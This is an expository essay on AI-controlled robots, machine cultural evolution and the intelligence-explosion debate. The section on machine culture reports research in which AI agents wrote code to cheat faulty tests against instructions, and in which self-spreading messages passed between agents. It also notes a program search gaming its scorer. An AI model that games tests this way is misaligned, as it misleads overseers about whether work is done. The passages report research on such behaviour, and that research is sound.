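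General language models can also control robots now, with very mixed results. In November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis tested nine of them on a simulated humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. The models wrote code to direct the robot while a separate program kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten tasks, then attempted the tasks in rooms with different layouts and lighting. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts (Laurente-Ticong, *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*).

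The models did far better at walking than at handling objects, which the average does not show. All nine got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in the rack. Whenever a robot put a box on a shelf, it squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers around it. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once, although they had the information that it was fragile.

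Another November test, Robots' Last Exam, helps show how much of the difficulty comes from having a body. It used complete jobs, such as making a drink in a simulated café. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that when the models controlled free-floating grippers, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5 of 16 jobs and Astra completed one. When they had to use a simulated two-armed robot with ordinary joints, all nine models failed every job. Planning is also a problem, since Fable completed 46 of 80 short tasks when the testers prepared the starting position for each.

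Yet a robot has already run 100 metres faster than any person. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, one finished in 8.86 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's record of 9.58 seconds. The fastest robot at the previous year's games took more than 20 seconds.

Robot bodies have also become much cheaper. Hindustan Times reports that the average price of a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, from about $82,600 to roughly $23,000. The New World puts the price of Unitree's R1 model at £4,500. Part of the fall may be because Unitree now sells smaller robots, since the R1 is only 1.2 metres tall. Low prices also aren't evidence that robots are useful, because more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research or collecting data.

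### Why running is easier than loading a washing machine

A robot can learn to run mostly in simulation. Engineers build a virtual copy of its body and reward it for moving fast without falling. Many copies practise at once, and falls do no damage. The engineers then transfer what the copies learned to a real robot. In a discussion published by AIhub (2026), the roboticist Joydeep Biswas credits this method and better hardware for humanoids that fall over less.

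The method works because the simulation has to model only a few things accurately, chiefly the robot's own body and the ground. Brian Machado, who runs the robot company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that dancing is relatively simple because "the floor doesn't do anything". A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water behave differently when picked up, and it is hard to write one simulation that covers them all. If the simulated pillow is slightly too stiff, a grip that works in simulation may fail on a real pillow.

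Small errors also matter less in walking than in handling objects. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Accordingly, commercial robots already deliver food and inspect underwater cables, while a robot that can assemble unfamiliar IKEA furniture is still at an early research stage.

However, some of the acrobatics are less impressive than they look. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, compares these robots to a blindfolded gymnast who has memorised a routine. The robots perform it perfectly until an obstacle, such as a kerb or a small child, gets in the way.

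Machines can practise both running and mathematics easily and find out quickly whether they have succeeded, even though running is hundreds of millions of years older. Ease of practice explains the order in which machines have gained abilities better than evolutionary age does. It also suggests that progress with robot hands would speed up if there were an easier way to practise or a way to manage with less practice. Roboticists disagree about whether anyone has found either.

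### Touch, data or better models

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that most companies are collecting the wrong data. In 2025 Tesla and Figure planned to train humanoids largely on videos of people using their hands. Brooks objects that this leaves out touch, on which human dexterity depends. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip. He describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

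He also has an explanation for why learning from huge amounts of data worked for speech, images and text. People had already spent a long time working out how to record and transmit them, so engineers knew which parts of the signal mattered. Telephone engineers, for example, had learned how far they could compress a voice before listeners stopped understanding it. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record, transmit and replay touch.

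The match experiment is less decisive than it looks. The woman did light the match, and she had learned how when she had feeling in her fingers, so the experiment doesn't show what somebody could learn without touch. When a reader told Brooks about a law clerk who was born without a sense of touch, he replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work requires. Robots without force sensors have also turned keys in locks, though about five times slower than a person and apparently only in locks they had trained on.

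Google DeepMind now seems to agree with Brooks that touch matters. Infobae reports that it trained Gemini Robotics 2.5 partly on 5,000 hours of touch data shared among different robots, about as many hours as a person is awake in a year. In July, before that model came out, Parada (2026) wrote in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that transferring skills from one robot body to another was "incredibly difficult". The shared data is meant to help with that. If it does, Brooks will have been right that touch was missing but perhaps too pessimistic about how long it would take to supply.

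Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, puts more weight on the amount of data. In a 2025 article in *Science Robotics*, he estimated that one person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Robots have nothing comparable to learn from. William Shi, head of European operations at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, told Hindustan Times that every company in the field has the same problem. AgiBot runs a "data factory" where people control robots remotely in rooms such as a mock convenience store.

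A rough calculation shows that the shortage could be temporary. Companies shipped about 15,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If all of them recorded 20 hours of work a day, they would need about eight years to collect as many hours as Goldberg's reader. A million robots would need about six weeks. But an hour of repetitive work teaches a robot less than an hour of varied work, and companies are unlikely to sell a million robots until the robots are useful.

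In an interview in Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, Goldberg said that humanoids were very good at acrobatics but still couldn't tie a shoelace or chop vegetables. Other kinds of robot have laced shoes in laboratories and sliced cucumbers in demonstrations, so his remark would be a little too harsh if applied to robots in general. He was explaining why about 80% of some 3,000 people at a robotics conference had rejected the idea that humanoids would replace most human workers by 2050. Their vote is weaker evidence about dexterity than it seems, because someone could expect skilful robots by 2050 and still doubt they would take most jobs.

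The optimists believe that the methods behind language models will also work for robots. Many robot models today start as language models that can interpret images, then learn from recordings of robots at work. According to Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots*, these models share many components with language models and might improve as quickly. Rivière and Denain found early evidence for this approach. The Toyota Research Institute compared a broadly trained model with specialists each trained on a single task, and the broad model did at least as well on nearly every task.

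A stronger claim is that general models will need little robot data. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave language models control of a range of simulated and real robots. Understanding Robots reports that the best general model succeeded 5.5% of the time on a set of tasks with a robot arm, compared with 86% for a specialised model. Two months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. When an independent tester asked models to place a block in a bowl, Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded 5% of the time and Astra 95%.

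This jump is the best evidence for the optimists, because OpenAI had not designed Astra for robots. But placing a block in a bowl requires little dexterity, and Astra has to stop for seconds at a time to work out its next movement. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that, in another set of tests, Astra did very well on tasks that required knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with precise jobs like putting tubes in a rack, which specialised models did better.

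Better software around a model can also improve its performance. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which Astra used robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original controls and in all ten once it could adjust its speed and send several commands at once. The typical time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, but the method was still expensive, at nearly $13 an attempt.

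Alex Gajewski, an optimist who co-founded the robotics laboratory Pantograph, told Hindustan Times that if robot models advance as language models have, in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble others like itself. But Brooks predicted in September 2025 that humanoids with even minimal dexterity would not be profitable for more than ten years. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids, expects it to be ten years before robots do useful work in homes. Goldberg gives no date, but his argument implies that progress will come first in jobs like warehouse picking, where robots can pay for themselves while they collect data.

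The next few general models should help settle the question. If the optimists are right, each model will handle unfamiliar objects better than the last, even without much new robot data. If Goldberg is right, improvements will depend mainly on how many hours of varied work robots have recorded. If Brooks is right, the models will get better at identifying which clothes to wash together, but robots will keep dropping the clothes until engineers greatly improve the robots' sense of touch.

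## Can machines carry cultural evolution forward?

If one robot learned to load a dishwasher, its manufacturer could copy the skill to every robot of the same model overnight. A person with the same skill has to teach each apprentice separately, and natural selection would need many generations to build anything like it into a species. Moravec based his most distant forecasts on this difference. He thought that skills and ideas already evolve much faster than genes, and that machines could let them keep evolving without people.

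### Two heredities

Moravec regarded culture as a second heredity beside DNA, passed from mind to mind through example, language, books and, lately, machines. It still depends on DNA because ideas need living brains. But in 1991 he judged culture to be "by far the larger part of us" in information content, and thought it was steadily taking over the functions of biology. People had moved more and more essential work outside their heads, first with memory aids such as poetry, then with written records, and now with machines that do some of the thinking. A fully intelligent robot would complete the process, and culture could then exist on its own.

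He was right about the amount of information. The human genome would fit in about 750 megabytes, while a library of a million books holds more than a thousand times as much. However, this difference doesn't show that culture matters more, since the genome also builds the brains that read the books.

Moravec argued in the 1970s that genetic and cultural evolution are "essentially the same" process. Both try many possibilities, keep the best and combine successes from different lines. In his view, culture is faster because people can predict some results without trying them, and because its successes bring wealth, population growth and better communication, which allow more experiments.

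### From clay to computers

Moravec's phrase "genetic takeover" comes from a 1982 book by Graham Cairns-Smith, a chemist at the University of Glasgow. Cairns-Smith had proposed in the 1960s that the first things to evolve were clay crystals. A growing crystal repeats the pattern of the layer beneath, including its flaws, and pieces that break off can start new crystals. Patterns that helped the clay grow or spread would have become more common. Some clays might have benefited from organic molecules that formed on them, until one kind of molecule, an ancestor of DNA, became better at copying itself and no longer needed the clay. Moravec compares people to the clay and machines to the molecules that took over from it.

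Nobody has shown that life began this way, and most researchers prefer other explanations. The theory illustrates how one system of heredity could develop inside another and then outlast it, but Moravec can't use it as a precedent.

The biologist Richard Dawkins gave a more general theory in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He called anything that gets copied a replicator, and wrote that successful replicators last a long time, produce many copies and are copied accurately. Genes are replicators, and Dawkins suggested that tunes, catchphrases and ways of making pots are too. He called such units of culture "memes". A meme can spread because it is catchy, even if it doesn't benefit the people who repeat it.

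In a 2008 talk, the psychologist Susan Blackmore proposed a third replicator, after genes and memes, made of information that machines copy, vary and select without human help. Machines must do all three, so a joke that people email to one another is still only a meme. Computers copy it, but people write it and choose whether to forward it.

### Who does the varying, copying and selecting?

Natural selection requires variation, inheritance, and differences that lead some variants to reproduce more than others. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) describe the cultural equivalents as variation, transmission and selection, and argue in *Machine Culture* that intelligent machines are changing all three. Chatbots, for example, pass on knowledge, and recommendation algorithms influence whom people learn from.

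Machines need the least help with variation. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against a Go champion that it estimated a human would choose once in 10,000 times. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) traces this move to games the program played against itself, not to imitation of people. The same review describes the opposing view of Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and others, who compare large models to markets and the printing press and argue that they reorganise what people have already written. That fairly describes much of what chatbots produce, but it doesn't fit AlphaGo's move.

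A computer can copy a model without error, but identical copies don't evolve, and most of what a copy learns during a conversation is lost when the conversation ends. The next model inherits only what its developers build into it through the data and methods they choose. AI already writes much of the code for this work, but companies still decide what to train and when.

People also do most of the selecting. Developers keep the versions that score well, customers choose among products, and investors pay for the chips. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes human preferences as shaping the evolution of machine behaviour.

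Machines can evolve while still depending on people. Farmers bred maize from a wild grass by choosing which seeds to plant, and it changed enormously. But its kernels stay fixed to the cob, so it can barely reproduce without people. AI models similarly meet the conditions for evolution only because people copy, select and fund them. Their rapid improvement therefore doesn't show that they could keep evolving without people, and most of them fail Blackmore's test.

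Machines can also contribute to human culture without having a culture of their own. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution* describes a 2022 experiment in which people imitated an AI's solutions, which were unintuitive but better than their own. The effect didn't last because later learners didn't adopt the solutions. A follow-up, Brinkmann's *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), found that groups of people can preserve a machine's strategy if, among other conditions, they can learn it easily and see that it works better. In these experiments, the machines supplied the variation, while selection and transmission depended on people.

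### Retelling is not copying

The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that people copy ideas the way cells copy genes. He compares the spread of culture to that of laughter. One person's laugh can set off a whole room, but the listeners don't copy it, because they already know how to laugh. Similarly, a person who retells a story remembers the gist and rebuilds the rest. Versions stay similar because human minds tend to push them towards the same few forms, which Sperber calls attractors. *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises this as convergence through "biased transformation".

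If Sperber is right, selection can't easily accumulate small improvements, because the next retelling may undo them. If each retelling preserves an improvement 90% of the time, the improvement has about a 35% chance of surviving ten retellings.

This objection can also apply to machines, because although they can copy files exactly, agents often communicate in ordinary language instead. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) passed messages designed to spread themselves along chains of AI agents. The agents met in pairs, then forgot the meeting except for what they had saved in files. Some messages kept spreading while their content changed, because each agent reworded them. One that began by praising American technology ended up as a remark about the type of computer the agents were running on. The content changed less when agents copied the text word for word.

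Messages about different subjects also picked up the same themes, such as consciousness, persistence and science fiction. Sperber's theory would lead us to expect this, with the attractors coming from the models' training. The ideas traveled between machines without a person approving each step, which is closer to Blackmore's third replicator than most AI comes. But people had started the process, and a short warning in an agent's instructions made that agent almost immune.

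Habits can spread among agents as well. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly using one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that honest code could not pass. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to get past a test. Of the agents working alone, 7% broke this rule, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

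The agents' cheating resembles Sperber's example of laughter. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so the habit spread without agents copying one another's programs. A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. They had been told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

The habit was also hard to pass on to later agents. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat started a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but when the agents moved to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

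These experiments show cheating spreading between agents, but they do not show it improving cumulatively as it spreads. The models' weights, the numbers set by training, never changed, and nothing suggests that later agents cheated more skilfully than earlier ones. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so what spreads depends heavily on which model is exposed to it.

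### Evolution with foresight

Another objection to Moravec's analogy is that people improve ideas on purpose. *An Evolutionary Framework for Culture* (2012) argues that the changes people make while thinking an idea through far outweigh any random errors made in passing it on. Organisms don't improve their genes this way before passing them on. *Distilling the Essence of an Evolutionary Process* (2013) concludes that Darwinian processes may account for only a small part of cultural evolution.

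This is slightly overstated, because selection can act on deliberate changes as well as random ones. But the better the proposed changes are, the less selection is needed, just as a designer who gets most things right on paper needs few prototypes.

AI systems that search for better programs allow a rough measurement of this effect. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, introduced, needs a person to supply a starting program and a way of scoring results. It then repeats the same steps:

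1. It picks some earlier programs from its database.
2. It shows them, with their scores, to a language model, which proposes changes.
3. It runs the changed program and scores it.
4. It stores the result for use in later rounds.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes this loop as mimicking natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations. These mutations are educated guesses rather than random errors. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used smaller language models and needed millions of proposals. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, and it does better with stronger models. Other improvements, such as giving the model more feedback, contributed to this reduction, but better guesses also replaced some of the trial and error.

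Foresight therefore weakens the analogy with natural selection without making fast progress less likely. If anything, it makes progress faster, but it also means we can't infer how fast from the pace of biological evolution.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square grids) of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The textbook method takes 64. Using Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49, and no one had improved on that for complex numbers in 56 years. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. It also sped up the training of the language model it was using.

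Such searches can build on their own results. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to ω, the exponent for which multiplying two n × n matrices takes roughly n^ω steps when n is large. The researchers got better results when each new program started from the best solution its parent program had found. In biological evolution, offspring seldom inherit what their parents learned in this way.

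How much improvement accumulates is less clear. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analysed 121 runs of four similar systems, each lasting 100 rounds. On mathematical problems, the best program typically had only six ancestors, and most of the search went into branches that contributed nothing to it. About 30% of the lines of code the systems added were lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage. When the researchers took 15 programs from the middle of runs and tuned only the numbers in them, 13 did at least as well as their runs' final results.

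Pelleriti and colleagues also repeated the requests that had led to breakthroughs. The language model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new program typically achieved 76% of the original's score, so the model could achieve much of the gain without that particular lineage. The researchers did not test AlphaEvolve itself, and longer runs might accumulate more.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of accumulation. The system started with a simple coding agent that rewrote its own tools and working methods. It tested each new version and kept every one that could still edit code, including those with low scores. After 80 rounds, the success rate had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another test, Polyglot.

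Two comparisons suggest that the improvements built on one another. When the original agent did all the rewriting, progress soon tapered off. When the system kept only its latest working version, one bad change made later improvements harder. The best agent's ancestry included two steps where the score fell, so a search that discarded every version that scored lower than its parent would have missed it.

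*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) comes closer to culture by having groups of agents share experience, so an agent can learn from agents besides its direct ancestors.

Still, people supplied almost everything around the Darwin Gödel Machine. They chose the tests, wrote parent-selection rules that the system couldn't change, and paid for runs of about two weeks. They also supplied the language model, which stayed the same throughout. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future versions might retrain it, a much more expensive step.

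Someone also has to check that a higher score means a better program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve sometimes finds "meaningless progress", such as a program that gets a falsely high score by returning an unexpected type of data. Human culture has no single scorer, and its inventions keep creating new problems to solve, as when cars created a need for traffic lights.

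Computer scientists call this open-endedness. *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) describes a workshop at which Ken Stanley reported an experiment in which mazes evolved alongside programs that solved them. When a program solved a maze, both could reproduce. The mazes and programs became more complex and varied, but Stanley acknowledged that the mazes were still only mazes. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine are more useful, but they don't choose their own problems either.

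### Why did humans advance so quickly?

Our own species is the strongest historical evidence for the power of culture. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago, and our brains are now about three times as large as chimpanzees' brains. For most of that time, our ancestors' tools changed very slowly. Then, in roughly 12,000 years, people went from the first farms to spacecraft, which is far too fast for genetic change to explain. If a modest biological change made this progress possible, a modest change to a machine might have an equally abrupt effect.

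Yudkowsky attributes the difference mainly to brains. In his 2008 debate with Hanson and in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he argued that natural selection enlarged and adjusted an existing kind of brain without inventing a new one. Chimpanzees have brains about a third the size of ours, yet they don't have a third of our technology. He also saw no sign that each further improvement in our ancestors' brains took much longer than the last. A single AI project might therefore pull far ahead of the rest of the world after a fairly small advance.

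Hanson thinks the crucial change came when humans could copy one another well enough for inventions to accumulate. He expects progress to come from many small innovations across a whole economy, not from one brilliant design, but he doesn't expect it to be slow. By his rough figures, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, the farming economy doubled about every thousand years, and the industrial economy doubles about every fifteen.

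Economic growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and more than 60-fold with industry. A third change of similar size would make the economy double in three weeks to three months. But two changes are very little to extrapolate from, and the figures for the distant past are uncertain.

Christiano argues in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to produce technology. A slightly better ability to accumulate culture was of little use to them, so simple changes that would have greatly improved that ability could remain unmade for millions of years. When our ancestors acquired those changes, the effect was sudden. AI companies are looking for useful abilities directly, so he expects them to find a mediocre version first and improve it step by step. Growth could still be very fast, but people would see it coming.

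This is a good reason not to expect machines to repeat the human pattern exactly. It is a weaker reason if companies are also aiming at the wrong target. They train models to do well on what they can measure, and a very important ability might not show up in those measurements until it is already strong.

### What Henrich's work adds

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, a contributor to *Machine Culture*, has collected much of the evidence that human success depends on culture. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he describes tests in which two-year-olds did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but were far better at learning from others. He also describes how the explorers Burke and Wills starved in the Australian interior in 1861, although local people lived well there. They ate a plant called nardoo without knowing how to prepare it safely. Their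 intelligence did not make up for lacking the knowledge that local people had accumulated over generations.

Henrich had earlier published a model of how a skill improves or declines. Everyone tries to imitate the most skilled person. Most do worse than their model, but a few get lucky and do better. The change in average skill per generation is

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where N is the number of learners, α is the typical loss in copying and β measures how much the results vary. Skill improves only if N is larger than exp(α/β − 0.577). If α is seven times β, that takes about 620 people. If it is ten times β, it takes about 12,000.

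The model shows how a small biological change could have a large effect, because a group slightly below the threshold loses its skills while one that learns slightly better begins to accumulate them. This supports Hanson's emphasis on copying, but it also shows how Yudkowsky's sudden change could happen. Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians seem to have lost some of their tools after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia, though archaeologists dispute that account.

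Applied loosely to machines, the model suggests that even a tiny population could make progress, because computers copy files without loss and α is therefore close to zero. But the rate of improvement grows only with the logarithm of the number of learners, so going from a thousand agents to a million would only about double it. The model also leaves out foresight, and agents that retell ideas in words still lose some of them.

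The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that machines can't repeat the jump humans made through culture, because they have already had it. Our ancestors gained so much from culture because nearly everything an animal learned had previously been lost when it died. AI developers already train each model on humanity's accumulated writing. The argument is strong for knowledge that people have written down, but weaker for what AI agents learn on the job, most of which they still lose. If millions of agents could reliably pool that experience, machines might get a second jump.

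### What would tell the explanations apart

Christiano proposed an economic test. If progress is gradual in his sense, world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. That would mean growth averaging about 19% a year over those four years, compared with about 3% now, before it reached 100%. A one-year doubling without an earlier four-year doubling would be strong evidence against his view. Yudkowsky expects regulation and slow adoption to keep AI's effects out of economic statistics until machines are already far ahead of people, so the test may come too late to be useful.

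The gap between competitors would provide evidence sooner. Yudkowsky's explanation would gain support if one laboratory made a modest change to its design and left its rivals years behind, while Hanson's would gain support if rivals kept catching up within months by copying methods and buying one another's products. So far, trends such as METR's measurements of task length have looked more like the steady improvement Christiano expects, although a jump could still come later.

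Researchers could also measure how much machines gain from better underlying models and how much from accumulated tools, which are a kind of culture. The Darwin Gödel Machine provides a small example. Its starting agent solved 20% of SWE-bench tasks with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19% with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the tools and methods accumulated over 80 rounds, the newer model solved 59.5%, so nearly all the gain came from those tools and methods. But when Zhang and colleagues gave the same tools to OpenAI's o3-mini, its score rose only from 23% to 33%, so the value of the tools depended on the model using them.

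Repeating this comparison over several generations of models would be a fairer test. If each new model does as well without the old tools as with them, the results would support Yudkowsky's emphasis on brains. If the tools keep adding as much as they did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Hanson and Henrich would have the better explanation, and forecasters should pay more attention to what machines can pass on to one another.

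## What must hold beyond human-level machines?

Even if machines match people in both thought and physical skill, Moravec's forecast still requires machines that keep improving their successors, factories that reproduce without human help, and a reason to leave the Earth. There is less evidence for each successive requirement.

### The last invention

The statistician I. J. Good worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, claimed that human survival depended on building such a machine early. His argument has four steps:

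1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

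The third step follows from the definition, but the fourth does not. If the machine is the best that people can build, and it designs better than people do, it can design something better than itself. This argument covers only one generation, and whether the successor can do the same depends on how hard the next improvement is.

Chalmers expects that, within decades of the first human-level AI, people will extend it to AI more intelligent than any human. Within further decades, he expects that AI to produce superintelligence, which would be as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

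The first extension, from human-level machines to more capable ones, depends on how developers reach human level. Copying a brain more accurately only gives a more faithful copy, so that method could stall at human level. A system that learns from data usually improves with a better learning method or more training. Today's models learn this way and already surpass nearly everyone at some tasks, so this extension seems fairly safe to assume.

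The second depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than its creator, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious obstacle within the argument itself, though he thinks people or machines are more likely to stop the process by choice.

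His argument also doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. It would work for programming ability, if better programmers write programs that are better at programming. Programming ability would then explode, while skill at medicine, diplomacy and folding shirts would improve only as far as it depends on programming.

In 1996 Yudkowsky made a related argument about speed. He supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, as the researchers experience them. Once machines do the research, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that only the researchers' thinking takes time. Building chip factories also takes years, however fast the researchers think.

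### Thorstad's five doubts

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and attacks the growth that is supposed to follow. The philosopher gives five reasons for doubt:

1. The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence. In a model of Bostrom's, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.
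2. Good ideas get harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.
3. A single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If engineers make nine tenths of a job instantaneous but can't speed up the rest, the job gets only ten times faster.
4. Resources and physical laws impose limits. Transistors are already approaching the size of atoms, and a new chip plant costs billions of dollars.
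5. Intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Between 1972 and 2022 the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

Thorstad's demand for evidence is fair, and Bostrom's eighteen-month figure doesn't meet it. A hyperbolic curve, one that reaches infinity at a definite date, can fit past data well and still fail as a forecast. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted such a curve to world population, and it reached infinity in 2026. The actual population is a little over eight billion. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) argues that these curves can still describe growth accurately for a limited period. That is true, but a forecaster needs to know when the period ends.

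The fifth reason is not clear-cut, because it depends on how improvement is measured. Thorstad cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. But on the usual rating scale, every 400 points a player gains multiplies their odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. The argument depends on how much more research a better machine can do, which neither ratings nor odds measure.

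### When harder ideas still arrive faster

A simple model shows why it matters so much. Suppose machines do all the research on AI software, and doubling the software's efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many machine researchers. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

Each doubling of efficiency then requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but there are twice as many researchers to do it. It therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

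| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain | Time for a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 16% longer | 22 years | About 120 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.08 | 5% shorter | 8 years | 13 years |
| 1.66 | 24% shorter | 3.9 years | 4.1 years |
| 2.42 | 33% shorter | 2.9 years | 3.0 years |

Good ideas get harder to find in every row, but in the last three rows researchers find them faster and faster, because the number of researchers grows more quickly than the difficulty.

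Apart from 1, the values of r come from a discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a 2025 reply to Thorstad and other critics that Tom Davidson wrote with a co-author. They concern software for linear programming, a mathematical method for making the best use of limited resources. A reader who checked the draft found that the study it relied on gave a central estimate of 1.08, while the co-author preferred 1.66, from a simpler calculation. The 90% confidence interval ran from 0.82 to 2.42. So the evidence leans towards acceleration, but it comes from one narrow kind of software and doesn't exclude a slowdown.

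Thorstad's best example of ideas getting harder to find also points towards acceleration. Bostrom assumed that computers improved at the rate of Moore's Law with roughly constant research effort. Thorstad objects that keeping Moore's Law going took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. But that is only about four doublings of research, while transistor counts doubled about 21 times over the same period, so r in the model would be about 5.

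Progress in chips would have produced an explosion only if research on chips had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, and it did not. Computers helped human engineers but did not replace them. The dispute is therefore more about whether better machines supply proportionately more research than about whether ideas get harder to find.

A critic in the same discussion doubted that they would, because running two copies of an AI is not like hiring two researchers with different training and ideas. The co-author replied that a company that hires ever more people has to accept less able candidates, whereas every copy of an imaginary engineer called Ava would be as good as the original and could retrain. The critic accepted this for a few copies, but predicted that a company staffed entirely by Avas would entrench all her blind spots.

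The critic's point could determine whether efficiency gains speed up or slow down. If doubling the number of copies raises research output by only half, each doubling of efficiency takes slightly longer than the last, even when r is 1.66. Developers could train different models to disagree with one another, but nobody knows how much that would help.

### A smaller explosion

Many defenders of the singularity hypothesis now claim less than Good did. *Rebooting the singularity* separates a weak version from a strong one, and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying. Similarly, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* judges the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI can do in ways that matter for safety.

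In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect roughly a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. Their forecast does not require machines to improve themselves or computing power to keep growing for long. It implies a tenfold speed-up, the same speed-up that remains possible in Thorstad's bottleneck example. Thorstad's argument therefore counts heavily against growth towards infinity, but much less against a decade of very fast progress.

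Speeding up research tenfold requires AI to take over the work that now fills nine tenths of the time. That is hard in fields where researchers spend much of their time waiting for clinical trials or training runs to finish.

### AI working on AI

The leading AI companies already leave most of their coding to AI, so machines are helping to build their successors. But if coding took up half of a research project's time and AI made it instantaneous, the project would go only twice as fast. People would still have to choose the experiments, wait for them and work out what the results meant. Expert reviewers have rejected papers by AI agents, which suggests that AI is weaker at this part of the work.

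AI has progressed quickly, but the trends don't show how much AI itself contributed, because companies have also been buying more chips every year. If the length of tasks that AI can complete began to double every two months, that might be because AI had become better at research or because it had more computing power. To separate the two, an outsider would have to know how much human work, machine work and computing power went into each model. Under Good's argument, progress should speed up even when spending and staff stay the same.

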